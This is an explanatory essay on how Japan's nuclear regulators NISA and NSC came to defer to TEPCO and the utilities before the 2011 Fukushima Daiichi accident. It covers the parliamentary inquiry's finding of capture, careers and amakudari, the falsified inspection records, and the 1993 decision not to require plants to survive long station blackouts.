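# Regulatory capture of nuclear safety oversight before the Fukushima Daiichi accident

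## The accident, the regulators and the parliamentary investigation

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and the tsunami that followed knocked out the electricity supply of a six-reactor power plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The cores of three reactors melted within four days. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and operated the plant, and two government bodies, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) and the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), regulated it. In July 2012 a commission of the Japanese parliament, the Diet, concluded that the accident was "manmade". It said that both regulators had given way to the companies they were supposed to control, and called this regulatory capture, an economists' term for a regulator coming to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

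### What happened at the plant

The earthquake struck at 14:46. Emergency systems immediately shut down Units 1, 2 and 3, which were running. Units 4, 5 and 6 were out of service for inspection. The shaking damaged the equipment that connected the plant to the grid, so emergency diesel generators took over. The tsunami arrived less than an hour after the earthquake. The main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the seawater rose to about 14. It flooded the generators, the switchgear that distributed their current and the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost battery power, but Unit 3 kept it until the early hours of 13 March.

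A station blackout is the loss of all alternating current, from both the grid and the emergency generators. It is dangerous because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Shutdown stops the splitting of uranium atoms, but the fragments of atoms already split are radioactive, and control rods cannot stop the heat from their decay. This heat is several per cent of full power in the first moments and declines over the following days. Water has to carry it out of the core and on to the sea. If the flow stops, the water in the reactor vessel boils away, and the exposed fuel overheats, gives off hydrogen and melts. Most means of moving the water at Fukushima Daiichi needed electricity, as did the gauges that showed operators how much was left. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), by the Diet commission (NAIIC), sets this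 out.

Core damage began first in Unit 1, at about 18:50 according to TEPCO's computer reconstruction, some three hours after the tsunami. Units 2 and 3 each had pumps that ran on the reactor's own steam, which delayed core damage there. Early on 13 March, operators at Unit 3 shut down the last such pump by hand with no replacement ready, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours. The government committee appointed by the cabinet to investigate the accident (ICANPS) judged this response inappropriate in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). Core damage began in Unit 3 that morning and in Unit 2 on the evening of 14 March. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the reactor buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4.

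About 150,000 people left their homes, nearly all of them under government orders. Sixty patients, many of them from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant, died in March 2011 from complications of the evacuation. NAIIC estimated that fallout left 1,800 square kilometres of Fukushima Prefecture with a radiation dose of 5 millisieverts a year or more.

### Who could give orders

TEPCO could strengthen its own plant whenever it chose, and Japanese safety policy relied heavily on the company to do so voluntarily. The Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC) was a lobby through which TEPCO and the other utilities bargained with the regulators as a bloc, and it had no authority to give orders. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promoted nuclear power and also housed the safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). The METI minister could instruct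 an operator directly in an emergency, as Banri Kaieda did on 12 March 2011 when he ordered TEPCO to inject seawater into Unit 1.

NISA, created in 2001, was the main regulator. It could require utilities to reassess their plants and could judge the results. An emergency law passed after a fatal accident at a uranium plant in 1999 also made it responsible for leading the response to a nuclear disaster. But there was no backfit rule, meaning a general legal duty on owners to bring old reactors up to new standards. The Diet commission later urged parliament to create one. NSC wrote safety guidelines and advised the government, but it did not issue orders to utilities. When it tightened the guideline on earthquake design in 2006, NISA had to turn it into a demand on the utilities.

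In practice this division of labour was unclear. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the investigations into the accident, reports that a private inquiry found NISA and NSC had both acted as regulators since 2001 without clearly defined roles, resulting in a "state of unaccountability". Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, similarly wrote in his foreword to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that responsibility was divided among several organisations and that it was not always clear where authority lay. The Japan Times (2015) quoted the same study as saying it was "not fully clear" which organisations had the authority to issue binding instructions on safety issues without delay.

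On the evening of 12 March, as a reactor was melting, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked whether pumping seawater into Unit 1 might restart the nuclear chain reaction. The chairman of NSC, NISA's deputy head and a senior TEPCO engineer were in the room. The government committee found that none of them gave a proper answer. The TEPCO engineer telephoned the plant to ask for the injection to stop while the prime minister's office considered the question.

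NISA may have failed to order protective measures before 2011 because it lacked the authority, or because it had the authority and did not use it. NAIIC firmly favored the second explanation. NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and it knew that TEPCO had made no preparations for this, yet it issued no compulsory instructions. The IAEA's finding leaves more room for the first explanation. Both can be true, since vague powers give officials who are reluctant to act a respectable reason not to.

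### Four inquiries, one with legal powers

By the end of 2011, four inquiries were under way in Japan. The government committee, led by Yotaro Hatamura, a Tokyo University specialist in how accidents happen, interviewed 772 people, mostly in private, and had no legal power to compel cooperation. Yoichi Funabashi, a former editor-in-chief of the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper, launched the private inquiry through a new think tank. It reported in February 2012 after more than 300 interviews, though TEPCO's top executives refused to take part. TEPCO's own inquiry, conducted by eight employees under a vice president, reported in June 2012 that nobody could have anticipated so large a tsunami. The company retreated from that position within a year.

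Opposition parties pushed for a Diet commission because they doubted that a cabinet could investigate itself. *Lessons From Fukushima* recounts that the Liberal Democratic Party, which had been in government while Japan built its reactors, also feared that the cabinet would use its own inquiry to blame earlier governments. Three opposition parties submitted a bill in August 2011, and the Diet passed it that autumn, creating the parliament's first independent commission.

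The commission's ten members took office on 8 December 2011. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* lists them as two medical doctors, two scientists, two lawyers, a diplomat, a businessperson, a journalist and a local resident. The chairman was Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan, who had briefly led the private inquiry before joining the commission. No member came from a utility or a nuclear regulator. This helped the commission's independence, but it also meant that people with little experience of running reactors had to judge technical decisions quickly.

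The commission's main asset was its legal power to obtain documents. If anyone refused a request, it could ask the Diet to use parliament's own investigative powers. This mattered in at least one important case, when NISA failed to answer several requests for papers on how the regulators had disposed of a proposed rule on station blackouts. The commission got the papers only after it invoked its right to demand them. The government committee had no comparable power, only a cabinet decision that called on everyone concerned to cooperate.

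In six months the commission's members and staff spent more than 900 hours on hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. They made nine visits to nuclear plants, sent three teams abroad and held town hall meetings with more than 400 evacuees. They sent a questionnaire to 21,000 households in the evacuation zones, and 10,633 replied. All 19 formal meetings were open to the public, and all but the first were streamed live in Japanese and English. However, some key witnesses testified in closed session, under a compromise between the parties that hearings should be "basically open". The commission chose its witnesses mainly from people who held responsible posts at the time of the accident, so its findings on decisions made in the 1990s presumably rest more on documents.

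The members left a good deal aside, partly for want of time and partly because it lay outside their mandate. They did not study:

- Japan's future energy policy, including whether to keep nuclear power at all
- the restart of reactors that had stopped after the accident
- spent fuel, or how to dismantle the damaged units
- who should pay if TEPCO could not
- government policy unrelated to nuclear safety
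- anything that required entering reactors with dangerous levels of radiation

Most of these omissions matter little to regulation, but the last one, the lack of an inspection, does. The commission suspected that the earthquake had damaged safety equipment in Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. Without an inspection it could not confirm this, and the other three inquiries did not share its suspicion.

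### The finding of capture

The commission attributed the accident to "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and to a lack of governance by all three. It traced the root causes to organisations and rules rather than to the competence of particular people. It also held that the direct causes were all foreseeable before 11 March 2011.

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry can acquire, because firms have a lot at stake in the rules and can offer politicians money and votes, while each member of the public has too little at stake to resist. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss narrowed the term in their edited book, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They count regulation as captured only if the industry, by its own intent and action,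 repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards its own interests, so a regulator that is merely idle or short of staff does not qualify.

An industry can capture its regulator in several ways. The most obvious is material reward, such as a well-paid job for an official after retirement, or money for a politician or a research institute. Also, if only the companies have the data and the engineers to interpret them, the regulator has to base its decisions on what they tell it, however honest its staff. More subtly, officials who have the same training as the industry's managers, meet them constantly and share their beliefs about the technology can come to see the industry's interest as the public's, without anyone being bought or deceived. This last form is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires intent by the industry, a difficulty that matters for Japan.

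NAIIC used its own definition when it called the relationship between the operators and the regulators a typical example of capture, "in which the oversight of the industry by regulators effectively ceases". This defines capture by its result, regardless of who caused it or whether anyone intended it. The definition is hard to meet, because NISA was still requiring reassessments from the utilities and accepting their reports. NAIIC's charge must therefore be that this work could no longer make a company do something it did not want to do.

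The commission gave more than one account of the relationship between the regulators and the power companies. Its full Japanese text, quoted in *Lessons From Fukushima*, describes the regulators as "prisoners" of the companies and the relationship between regulator and regulated as reversed. This is close to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, with FEPC's lobbying as the industry's action. Elsewhere the commission described a mutual interest. Both sides had told the public for years that nuclear power was safe, and both stood to lose if a new rule implied otherwise, because it might shut down existing reactors or help the plaintiffs in a lawsuit. On this account the regulators were not prisoners, because they wanted much the same thing as the utilities, partly for their own reasons.

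Kurokawa further confused the question of what caused the accident when he told foreign readers in his preface that it was a disaster "Made in Japan". He traced its fundamental causes to the country's culture, which he described as reflexively obedient, reluctant to question authority, and insular. According to a reply on the energy-policy site GEPR (2012), regulatory capture is plainly not peculiar to Japan, since Japanese borrowed the economic term from English. If national character caused the accident, a new regulator staffed by the same people would behave much like the old one, and other countries would have little to learn. If Japan's regulatory arrangements caused it, different arrangements might help, and similar ones elsewhere might fail in the same way. The commission's recommendations are mostly based on the second explanation.

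The commission wrote that a lack of expertise had "resulted in" capture, and described regulators who knew less than the companies they supervised. It added that NISA's place inside METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power, made things worse. In its English summary, the commission hardly mentioned money or jobs, apart from recommending that a no-return rule, which bars regulatory staff from moving back to the ministries that promote the industry, be applied without exception.

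## How the regulators depended on the ministry and the industry

NISA had been part of METI since 6 January 2001, when a government reorganisation merged regulatory work that the old trade ministry and the Science and Technology Agency had shared. In *On the New Nuclear Safety Regulation* (2004), NISA told a government planning council that it now regulated power reactors, fuel factories, reprocessing plants and waste stores, while the education ministry kept research reactors. NISA's senior staff included one deputy for general industrial safety and three for nuclear matters.

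### A safety agency inside METI

Masaya Yasui, who helped build the staff of NISA's successor, recalls in *What the Organisational Culture of the Nuclear Regulation Authority's Secretariat Aimed For* that NISA belonged to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, METI's energy policy arm. NISA called itself a "special institution", effectively independent of the ministry, according to Eco-Business' *Japan's nuclear regulatory reform may be easier said than done*.

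METI also supervised the electricity business, so TEPCO dealt with the ministry on much more than safety. NAIIC's full Japanese report traces the company's power over NISA to this wider relationship. TEPCO pressed the regulators through FEPC, and this pressure was effective because the company was close to METI, NISA's parent ministry. To impose an expensive rule, NISA would have had to oppose one of its own ministry's main partners. TEPCO in turn relied on METI to take final responsibility for nuclear policy and tended to follow the ministry's wishes.

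A 2006 dispute is the clearest evidence that NISA's position changed a decision. NSC had begun to consider revising its nuclear emergency guideline to include international standards for protecting residents. NISA objected that the new standards would make people living near the plants more anxious, and it worried about the effect on a METI programme to burn fuel containing recycled plutonium in ordinary reactors. NSC could not make a convincing case that the standards would help residents and in effect shelved them. Study groups went on discussing the matter from 2007, and an NSC panel was about to start a full revision when the accident happened.

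Any regulator might hesitate to alarm the public, wherever it sits in government. But the safety agency would have had no reason to concern itself with the recycled fuel programme if its own ministry had not been promoting it.

### Careers

Like other Japanese ministries, METI recruited most of its career officials straight from university, promoted them largely by year of entry and moved them to a new post every few years, sometimes at NISA. A NISA official might have come from an office that promoted nuclear power and might return to one, and superiors at METI would decide the next post. Even without instructions, such an official could see that forcing a reactor to close might harm their career.

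According to NAIIC's Japanese report, this system produced a "single-track" elite for whom following precedent and protecting the organisation became an important mission. Yasui and his colleagues evidently agreed that staffing was part of the problem, because when they built NISA's successor they wanted its officials to be unlike both the old regulators and those in the policy ministries. NAIIC itself proposed a no-return rule.

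A second link between the ministry and the industry was *amakudari* (literally "descent from heaven"), the practice by which senior officials retire into jobs at companies or bodies that their ministry has dealt with. In May 2011 METI reported that 68 of its former officials had taken jobs at 12 power companies over 50 years. One of them, Toru Ishida, had headed the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy until 2010 and became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011. He resigned that April, after the accident.

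The figure averages between one and two people a year from the whole ministry, not only its safety staff. It covers only moves to power companies, so it leaves out officials who went to reactor manufacturers or industry associations. Nuke Power Talk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, argued that *amakudari* makes real independence difficult because it institutionalizes the movement of staff. The post conceded that people move between government and industry in other countries too, and that some movement is probably useful because regulators need to understand the problems of the people they regulate.

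In its conclusions, NAIIC did not link any particular safety decision to a promised job. The rotation of serving officials probably mattered more than retirement into utility jobs, because it affected ordinary NISA staff throughout their careers, while only a few senior people could expect a utility post. This judgement is based on incentives, not on the count.

### Knowledge

NISA was poorly equipped to argue with company engineers who knew the plants better. Its director general in March 2011, Nobuaki Terasaka, was an economics graduate. A cabinet order fixed the number of METI's nuclear safety inspectors at 163, for a country with 54 commercial reactors as well as fuel factories and other sites.

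NISA inspected each plant once every 13 months and checked safety measures every quarter, and The Washington Times (2011) reported that it made no surprise visits. Tetsuya Endo, a member of the private inquiry and a former acting chair of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, writes in *Participation in the Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Accident* (2012) that the inquiry found inspections had become formalities in which officials checked a list of predetermined items. The inquiry also found that many of those involved sensed something was wrong but thought speaking out would achieve nothing.

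From October 2003 NISA had a technical support body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), which carried out inspections and analysis. JNES could contradict the industry. After the accident, its calculations indicated that a small leak of cooling water in Unit 1 was possible, which supported NAIIC's suspicion of earthquake damage, which TEPCO denied. Before the accident, however, JNES could only advise, and NISA decided whether to issue orders based on its work.

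NAIIC's statement that a lack of expertise "resulted in" capture is too simple. Its Japanese report acknowledges that fear of lawsuits and NISA's place in METI also held the regulators back. Better engineers would not have removed either constraint. In at least one important case, NISA had information that the utilities lacked. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the United States ordered its nuclear plants to prepare equipment and training for a complete loss of power. NISA learned of these measures but did not tell the utilities. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done so.

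One large effect of the knowledge gap was that the industry's proposals became the starting point for regulation. The commission wrote that the regulators had accepted FEPC's models for new rules without question. The regulators also asked operators about their intentions before introducing a rule. Regulators normally consult industry, and need to in order to write workable rules, but at NISA and NSC the operator's answer could settle the matter because officials had little knowledge with which to challenge it.

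### Advisers, donations and missing records

University engineers could in principle have supplied the independent knowledge that NISA lacked. They filled the expert panels of both regulators, and NSC's commissioners came largely from the same circles. But the utilities and manufacturers were these professors' natural research partners and often hired their students.

On 1 January 2012 the *Asahi Shimbun* reported that 24 of 89 NSC commissioners and panel members had received donations from the nuclear industry, totalling about 85 million yen over five years. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the NSC at the time of the accident, was one of them. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a reactor manufacturer, had donated 4 million yen for his research while he was a professor at the University of Tokyo. Such donations were legal and common in engineering faculties, and Madarame's came before he joined the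 commission.

The sums are small for a working laboratory, and a donation does not show that a professor changed a vote. The greater risk is that, if research on reactors depends on industry support, most of the people qualified to sit on a safety panel will have worked with the industry and learned to see the technology as it does. NAIIC called the relationship between operators, regulators and scholars "totally inappropriate" and found that FEPC had lobbied academics as well as officials. Endo uses the common Japanese phrase "nuclear village" for this community, in which he includes politicians and the mass media. He describes people who "took hints from each other" until inertia set in.

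Few outsiders could see how these people reached their decisions. NAIIC found that officials and companies left no records, in order to avoid responsibility. NISA once told TEPCO orally to review its assumptions about tsunamis, and those who heard the instruction did not share it within the company. Such an order is easy to ignore because it commits the official who gives it to very little and outsiders cannot tell that it was given.

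The lack of minutes also protected concessions from criticism, because regulators could drop a rule without publishing reasons that other engineers could challenge. NAIIC wanted the next regulator to keep minutes of its dealings with utilities, ministries and politicians and, in principle, to publish them. It also wanted to keep the companies out of advisory committees' decisions.

### The falsified inspection records

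The regulators received a severe warning about their dependence on TEPCO in July 2000, when Kei Sugaoka wrote to the trade ministry. Sugaoka was an American inspector who had worked for General Electric, the supplier of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi. He reported that in 1989 he had found cracks in that reactor's steam dryer, which sits above the core and removes water droplets from the steam on its way to the turbine. He wrote that TEPCO had hidden the damage and had wanted it edited out of the inspection video.

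In December 1999, after that year's uranium plant accident, the Diet amended the reactor law so that workers could report violations to the responsible minister with legal protection. Sugaoka's report was an early one under this system, and the regulator failed to protect him when it disclosed his identity to TEPCO. It then took two years to establish what had happened, while TEPCO's reactors kept running.

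On 29 August 2002 NISA announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection or repair records across all three of TEPCO's nuclear plants. Some concerned cracks in core shrouds, the steel cylinders that surround the fuel. TEPCO's chairman, president and three other senior figures resigned. Later that autumn it emerged that TEPCO staff had also pumped air into Unit 1's containment during tests to disguise a leak. The containment is the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material if the reactor fails. NISA ordered Unit 1 to stay shut for a year, and by April 2003 all 17 of TEPCO's reactors were out of operation for inspection.

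NISA could thus punish a utility severely once the facts were public, but it was much weaker at finding them because it relied on records the company produced. Companies were tempted to falsify those records partly because of the rules. Japan had no standard for how large a crack a part in service could safely have, so reporting even a harmless one could mean a long and expensive shutdown.

In response, a law passed in December 2002 made the companies' own inspections a legal duty and provided for standards on cracks. The government set up JNES the next year, and the maximum fine for a false report rose to the equivalent of $1.2 million. The Washington Times found in May 2011 that no utility had ever received that penalty and that TEPCO had never paid a fine over falsified records.

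The government also demanded stricter quality assurance from the companies, as it had after other scandals. They had to document more procedures, and 163 inspectors had to check them. Japanese lawyers pointed out at the time that such systems can turn into mere paperwork, and Endo's account of inspections by checklist suggests that this happened. Although the scandal had shown the regulator deferring to a company, the government's response consisted mostly of new duties for companies, and NISA stayed inside METI.

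### Why the second check did not work

Japan's government had recognised the conflict between promotion and regulation long before NISA existed. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Changes in the Nuclear Safety Regulation System*, an advisory panel recommended in July 1976 that each ministry regulate its own kind of reactor from start to finish, which put commercial power plants under the trade ministry. Since these ministries also had a duty to develop nuclear energy, the government created the NSC in 1978 to check their work. This separated safety from promotion among the advisory commissions, but the ministries that made the decisions remained responsible for both.

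Under the "double check", NISA reviewed each application to build a reactor, and NSC then reviewed it again. This could work reasonably well for a new plant, because the utility still needed a licence. It was poorly suited to reactors that had been running for decades, where the important question was whether to make the owner change something. NSC could only make recommendations, in the prime minister's name. Its guidelines were internal rules without the force of law, although officials used them as criteria for licences.

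NISA and NSC also relied on largely the same specialists and the same information from the utilities, so both reviews could miss the same mistake or convenient assumption. When NSC did want to go further than NISA, in 2006, it backed down.

International practice arranges nuclear safety in five layers of defence. The first three prevent faults and keep accidents within what the plant was designed to handle, the fourth deals with more severe accidents, and the fifth protects people if radioactive material escapes. Testimony to NAIIC established that NSC knew Japan's arrangements covered only the first three and accepted this. Well before the Fukushima accident, some insiders had argued that, as reactor designs became standard, NSC should spend less effort repeating NISA's licence reviews and more on auditing how NISA regulated existing plants. Others wanted to strengthen NSC's independence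 or take NISA out of METI.

### The 2007 review

In June 2007 a team assembled by the IAEA reviewed Japan's regulatory system at the government's invitation. According to Eco-Business, the team found that the responsibilities of NISA, NSC and other bodies "seem intertwined" and recommended that the roles of the two regulators be "clarified", especially in producing safety guidelines.

The reviewers criticized NISA's independence less than later accounts tend to imply. They accepted that NISA was in effect independent of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, and suggested only that the law might reflect this more clearly. They thus saw a weakness in NISA's formal independence, which the law grants, but not in its actual independence, which is how freely a regulator decides in practice. NISA had objected to the emergency standards barely a year earlier. A visiting team can read statutes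 and interview officials, but it is unlikely to learn about a rule that was never issued because one official persuaded another to drop it.

The government took no substantial action on the advice. After the accident NISA's spokesman, Hidehiko Nishiyama, at first defended the system. A month later he told reporters that the thinking until then had been to leave safety to "the same group that both promotes and regulates the industry". In May 2011 the IAEA sent another team, which said Japan should ensure "regulatory independence and clarity of roles" in all circumstances. By June the cabinet was planning to take NISA out of METI (The Japan Times, *time to give nuke watchdog teeth*, 2011).

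## How a station-blackout requirement was dropped in 1993

In 1991 the NSC set up a working group to consider whether Japanese reactors should have to survive a long station blackout. In 1993 the group left the existing guideline unchanged and gave reasons that TEPCO had largely written. Officials and companies usually kept no record of such dealings, but this group's papers survived, so the concession can be traced from draft to draft.

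### The 1990 guideline

The design guideline in force in 2011 dated from 30 August 1990 and was partly revised in 2001, according to an NSC subcommittee paper of March 2012. Guideline 27 required designers to ensure that a reactor could shut down safely and stay cool during a "short-term" loss of all alternating current. In a commentary, NSC added that designers need not consider a long loss, because they could expect the operator to repair the power lines or the emergency generators. The Japan Times obtained the text after the accident and published this reasoning.

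Another sentence of the commentary weakened even the short-term requirement. If the emergency supply was reliable enough, for example because it ran all the time, designers did not have to assume a blackout at all.

NSC did not define "short-term" in the guideline, but in practice regulators and utilities took it to mean 30 minutes or less. Miyasaka (2021), a former government nuclear researcher, points out in *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* that NSC carried the wording over unrevised from the 1977 guideline, which was older than NSC. NSC had therefore kept the provision after the core meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

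The NSC's guidelines lacked the force of law, but Japanese officials told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after the accident that utilities complied with them as though they were requirements, according to the NRC staff report *A comparison of U.S. and Japanese regulatory requirements in effect* (2013).

The utilities may have influenced the wording from the start. Yoshihiko Sasaki, the first head of NISA, said at a symposium in January 2012 that the utilities had a strong say in drafting the guideline. The private inquiry conjectured that this might help explain the restriction to a "short" blackout.

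### The American rule

American regulators had once held much the same view. According to NRC training material, people considered a simultaneous loss of the grid and a plant's own generators "incredible", so designers did not have to plan for it. A major American risk study in 1975 found that blackouts contributed substantially to the risk of core damage. The NRC began to consider a blackout rule in 1980 and adopted one in July 1988, aiming to keep the risk of core damage from a blackout to about one in 100,000 per reactor per year. *Evaluation of Station Blackout Accidents at Nuclear Power Plants*, a companion report by an NRC engineer, Baranowsky, set out the technical findings.

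The rule required each plant to cope with a blackout for a specified time, meaning that it had to keep the core cool and the containment intact without alternating current. NRC based this time on four things:

- how many emergency generators the plant had
- how reliable the generators were
- how often the plant was likely to lose the grid
- how long it would probably take to get the grid back

A plant with unreliable generators in a storm-prone area therefore had to be able to withstand a blackout for longer than one with reliable generators and a stable grid. American plants ended up with coping times of four to eight hours.

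Both countries considered the reliability of power lines and backup generators. The NRC used it to decide how long a plant had to survive without either, while the NSC used it to decide that long blackouts did not need to be considered. The American approach is safer if the reliability estimate is wrong, because the plant can still survive for a few hours.

But the NRC's guidance on coping times under the American rule left out floods and earthquakes as causes of losing the grid, so a utility could comply with pumps and batteries that a large wave would destroy.

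French regulators also required measures against blackouts from the 1980s, and Électricité de France, the national utility, planned for a blackout lasting one day. In December 1999 a storm drove the Gironde river over the protective wall at the company's Blayais plant and flooded pumps and distribution equipment. The company then began planning for a three-day blackout and strengthened its flood defences.

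### The working group

The Japan Times reported that the Nuclear Safety Commission set up its working group because other countries had begun requiring preparations for long blackouts. The archived proposal is dated 23 April 1991. The group brought together five experts and people from TEPCO, Kansai Electric Power and the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state laboratory that worked with the power companies.

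At first the group seems to have been moving towards a change. After receiving an outline of its report, the utilities objected to adding blackouts to the guideline. Kansai Electric commented that requiring plants to be designed for a blackout would fundamentally alter the established approach to safety, and that revising the guideline would be going too far. TEPCO argued that singling out one kind of severe accident would be unbalanced. It preferred to leave blackouts to accident management, the measures that companies were to prepare voluntarily.

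The draft for the group's seventh meeting, on 25 August 1992, adopted the utilities' position. It concluded that neither the guideline nor plant operation needed any particular change, and the group kept this conclusion in its final report.

Two months later, in October 1992, the NSC secretariat sent the utilities a document telling them to "write a composition" on why measures against blackouts longer than 30 minutes were unnecessary, The Japan Times reported. The utilities were to explain the basis for the 30-minute figure, using data on failures of the grid and other equipment, and why 30 minutes would remain adequate in future.

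It was reasonable for the secretariat to ask the utilities for data, which they held and any regulator would have needed. But it also asked them for reasons to support an answer it had already settled on. The papers contain no similar request for arguments against that answer, although the state laboratory had people on the working group and had opened a severe-accident research unit in 1984.

TEPCO replied that Japan's outside power lines and diesel generators were highly reliable and that operators had procedures for a blackout. It said the American guidance would require Japanese plants to withstand a blackout for four hours, and that they could already do so for at least five. It concluded that the plants would be safe enough if staff took the right steps. Kansai Electric added that the risks were extremely low and did not belong in the guideline. The working group put TEPCO's text into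 its report almost unchanged.

TEPCO's argument is odd because, if its plants already exceeded the American standard, a similar Japanese standard would have cost it little in new equipment. The utilities' comments on the outline suggest they were more worried that, once regulators accepted that a long blackout could happen, plaintiffs and local residents might ask what else the existing designs had left out.

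The group finished its 96-page report on 11 June 1993. It acknowledged that a long blackout could damage the core, and that the United States and France had rules to guard against one. It judged a blackout unlikely in Japan because the power supply was reliable, and expected workers to restore power soon if one occurred. It also recommended training operators for blackouts and calculating the risk separately for each plant. Miyasaka complains that everyone completely forgot this advice. That is a little harsh, since the utilities completed risk studies by 1994, though only for failures that began inside the plant.

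On 28 October 1993 NSC decided in principle not to publish the report. Engineers outside the group therefore could not check the reliability argument or point out what it omitted.

### Which regulator made the request

The best-known account of the episode, in NAIIC's English summary, is that NISA told the operators they need not consider a blackout and then asked them for a report justifying this. But NISA did not exist until January 2001, and the papers show that the October 1992 document came from the NSC secretariat, which was then part of the Science and Technology Agency. The papers and the summary otherwise match, so the summary almost certainly describes the same request and names the wrong body.

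NISA's place inside METI cannot explain the 1993 decision, which the NSC made eight years before NISA was founded. The NSC's secretariat sat in an agency that promoted nuclear research, but it did not supervise the electricity business, and power companies were not its ministry's clients. The NSC still turned to the utilities for its reasoning. Taking the safety agency out of METI would not, by itself, have prevented this.

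### Generators that fail together

Japan's grid really was reliable, and its diesel generators rarely failed. The mistake lay in what the working group inferred from this.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant has two emergency generators, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely, both generators fail together once in 10,000 times. If the plant also loses grid power once in 20 years, it will suffer a blackout about once in 200,000 years. With a third generator, this becomes once in 20 million years. A regulator could reasonably ignore a risk that small.

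Now suppose that one failure in 20 has a cause that disables every generator, such as contaminated fuel or a shared maintenance error. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of losing both generators is then:

- 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 from shared causes
- 0.0095 × 0.0095 = about 0.00009 from two separate failures

The total is about 0.0006, six times the earlier estimate. A third generator hardly helps, because the shared causes would disable it too and the chance cannot fall below 0.0005.

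Assuming that generators fail independently causes a larger relative error when the generators are more reliable. If each one fails once in 1,000 times, that assumption gives a one in a million chance of losing both. With the same share of common-cause failures, the true figure is about 51 in a million. The excellent performance of Japanese generators was therefore a poor reason to ignore common causes.

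A flood is the extreme case. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a tsunami covers the site, and that the earthquake behind it also cuts the grid. All the generators at ground level or below fail at once. With two generators, the expected number of blackouts per year is

0.05 × 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.001005.

This is about once in 1,000 years, roughly 200 times as often as the first estimate. Almost all of the risk now comes from the flood rather than from unreliable generators, so adding more generators to the same basement would make no difference. The probability of the flood cannot be estimated from records of ordinary generator failures.

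Risk analysts in the early 1990s knew that a single cause could disable several pieces of equipment, and their models could account for a shared mechanical fault. But Japanese utilities had left earthquakes and tsunamis out of their studies, partly because reliable methods for including them were still lacking. The working group had looked at foreign blackouts, some with external causes, but it based its conclusion on how well equipment worked in normal conditions.

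A flood also undermines the NSC's other reason, that workers would soon repair the lines or generators. At Fukushima Daiichi, they had to work in the dark among debris, and aftershocks and tsunami warnings interrupted them.

TEPCO's own procedures had the same weakness. The company assumed that a blackout would last no more than 30 minutes because the plant had several outside lines, backup generators and connections through which one reactor could draw power from another. On 11 March 2011 the earthquake cut all the outside lines, and the reactors next to Units 1 to 4 had no power to supply to them.

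Only one of the plant's emergency generators kept supplying power after the tsunami. Okamoto (2021) explains in *Discussion on Station Blackout* that this generator, at Unit 6, was air-cooled and high above the ground, and that the emergency power panel it supplied stayed dry inside the reactor building. Because it was air-cooled, it did not need the seawater pumps that the tsunami had destroyed. Units 5 and 6 shared its power, and neither suffered core damage. Similar generators for Units 2 and 4 also survived, but the switchgear they fed was under water, so the equipment between the generators and the pumps needed protection too.

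### Thirty minutes, eight hours, eleven days

The table sets the planning figures beside the actual outage in 2011.

| Duration | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | "Short-term" blackout under the Japanese guideline, and TEPCO's assumption in its procedures |
| 4 hours | What American guidance would have required of Japanese plants, by TEPCO's reckoning |
| 4 to 8 hours | Coping times of American plants under the 1988 rule |
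| Up to 8 hours | How long TEPCO expected to cope at Fukushima Daiichi on batteries |
| 3 days | Blackout for which Électricité de France planned after the 1999 flood |
| About 9 days | Time until grid power returned to Units 1 and 2, on 20 March 2011 |
| Nearly 11 days | Time until it returned to Units 3 and 4, on 22 March 2011 |

The outage lasted more than 400 times as long as the blackout in the guideline and at least 27 times as long as the longest blackout that American plants had to withstand. If the working group had copied the American rule, TEPCO could have declared on paper that Fukushima Daiichi complied, but the batteries of Units 1, 2 and 4 would still have flooded, and the core of Unit 1 would probably still have started to fail about three hours after the tsunami.

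NRC staff likewise warned in their comparison against assuming that American rules would have entirely prevented the accident. Even with working batteries, a coping time only postpones core damage. In 1994, American analysts studied a scenario at Peach Bottom, a plant with the same type of containment as Units 1 to 5 at Fukushima Daiichi, in which batteries ran cooling for six hours and nothing replaced them. They calculated that the water would fall to the top of the fuel after 15 to 17 hours and that melting would begin about two hours later. At Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's plant a few kilometres to the south, staff needed three days to restore cooling even though they had electricity throughout.

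Even if the NSC had adopted the requirement, it would not have obliged TEPCO to change the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The NSC's guideline applied to applications for new reactors or changes to old ones. Units 1 to 6 had received their construction permits between 1966 and 1972, and there was no backfit rule to extend the new standard to them.

The 1993 decision therefore mainly deprived Japan of the chance to keep working on the problem. A rule would have required someone to justify a coping time for each plant and to revisit it when new evidence arrived, as the French did after Blayais. The private inquiry similarly thought that the restriction to short blackouts may have discouraged study of those caused by external events, and that attention in 1993 had settled on how many hours a plant could last.

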